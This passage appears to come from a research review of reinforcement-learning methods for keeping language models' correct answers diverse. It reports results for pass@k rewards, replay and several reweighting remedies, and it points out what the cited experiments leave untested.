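In Gai and colleagues' comparison, using pass@k directly as the reward slightly improved pass@64 on mathematics but lowered pass@1, and training collapsed on Countdown.

These experiments don't compare differential smoothing, inverse probability scaling and Clip-Cov with one another, although the first two both reweight correct answers. They also don't test whether any of the remedies works better than using the same computation for more rollouts per prompt. The only test on a model as large as 32 billion parameters was of replay, and the strongest results for producing distinct correct answers come from tasks where a program can list every valid answer.
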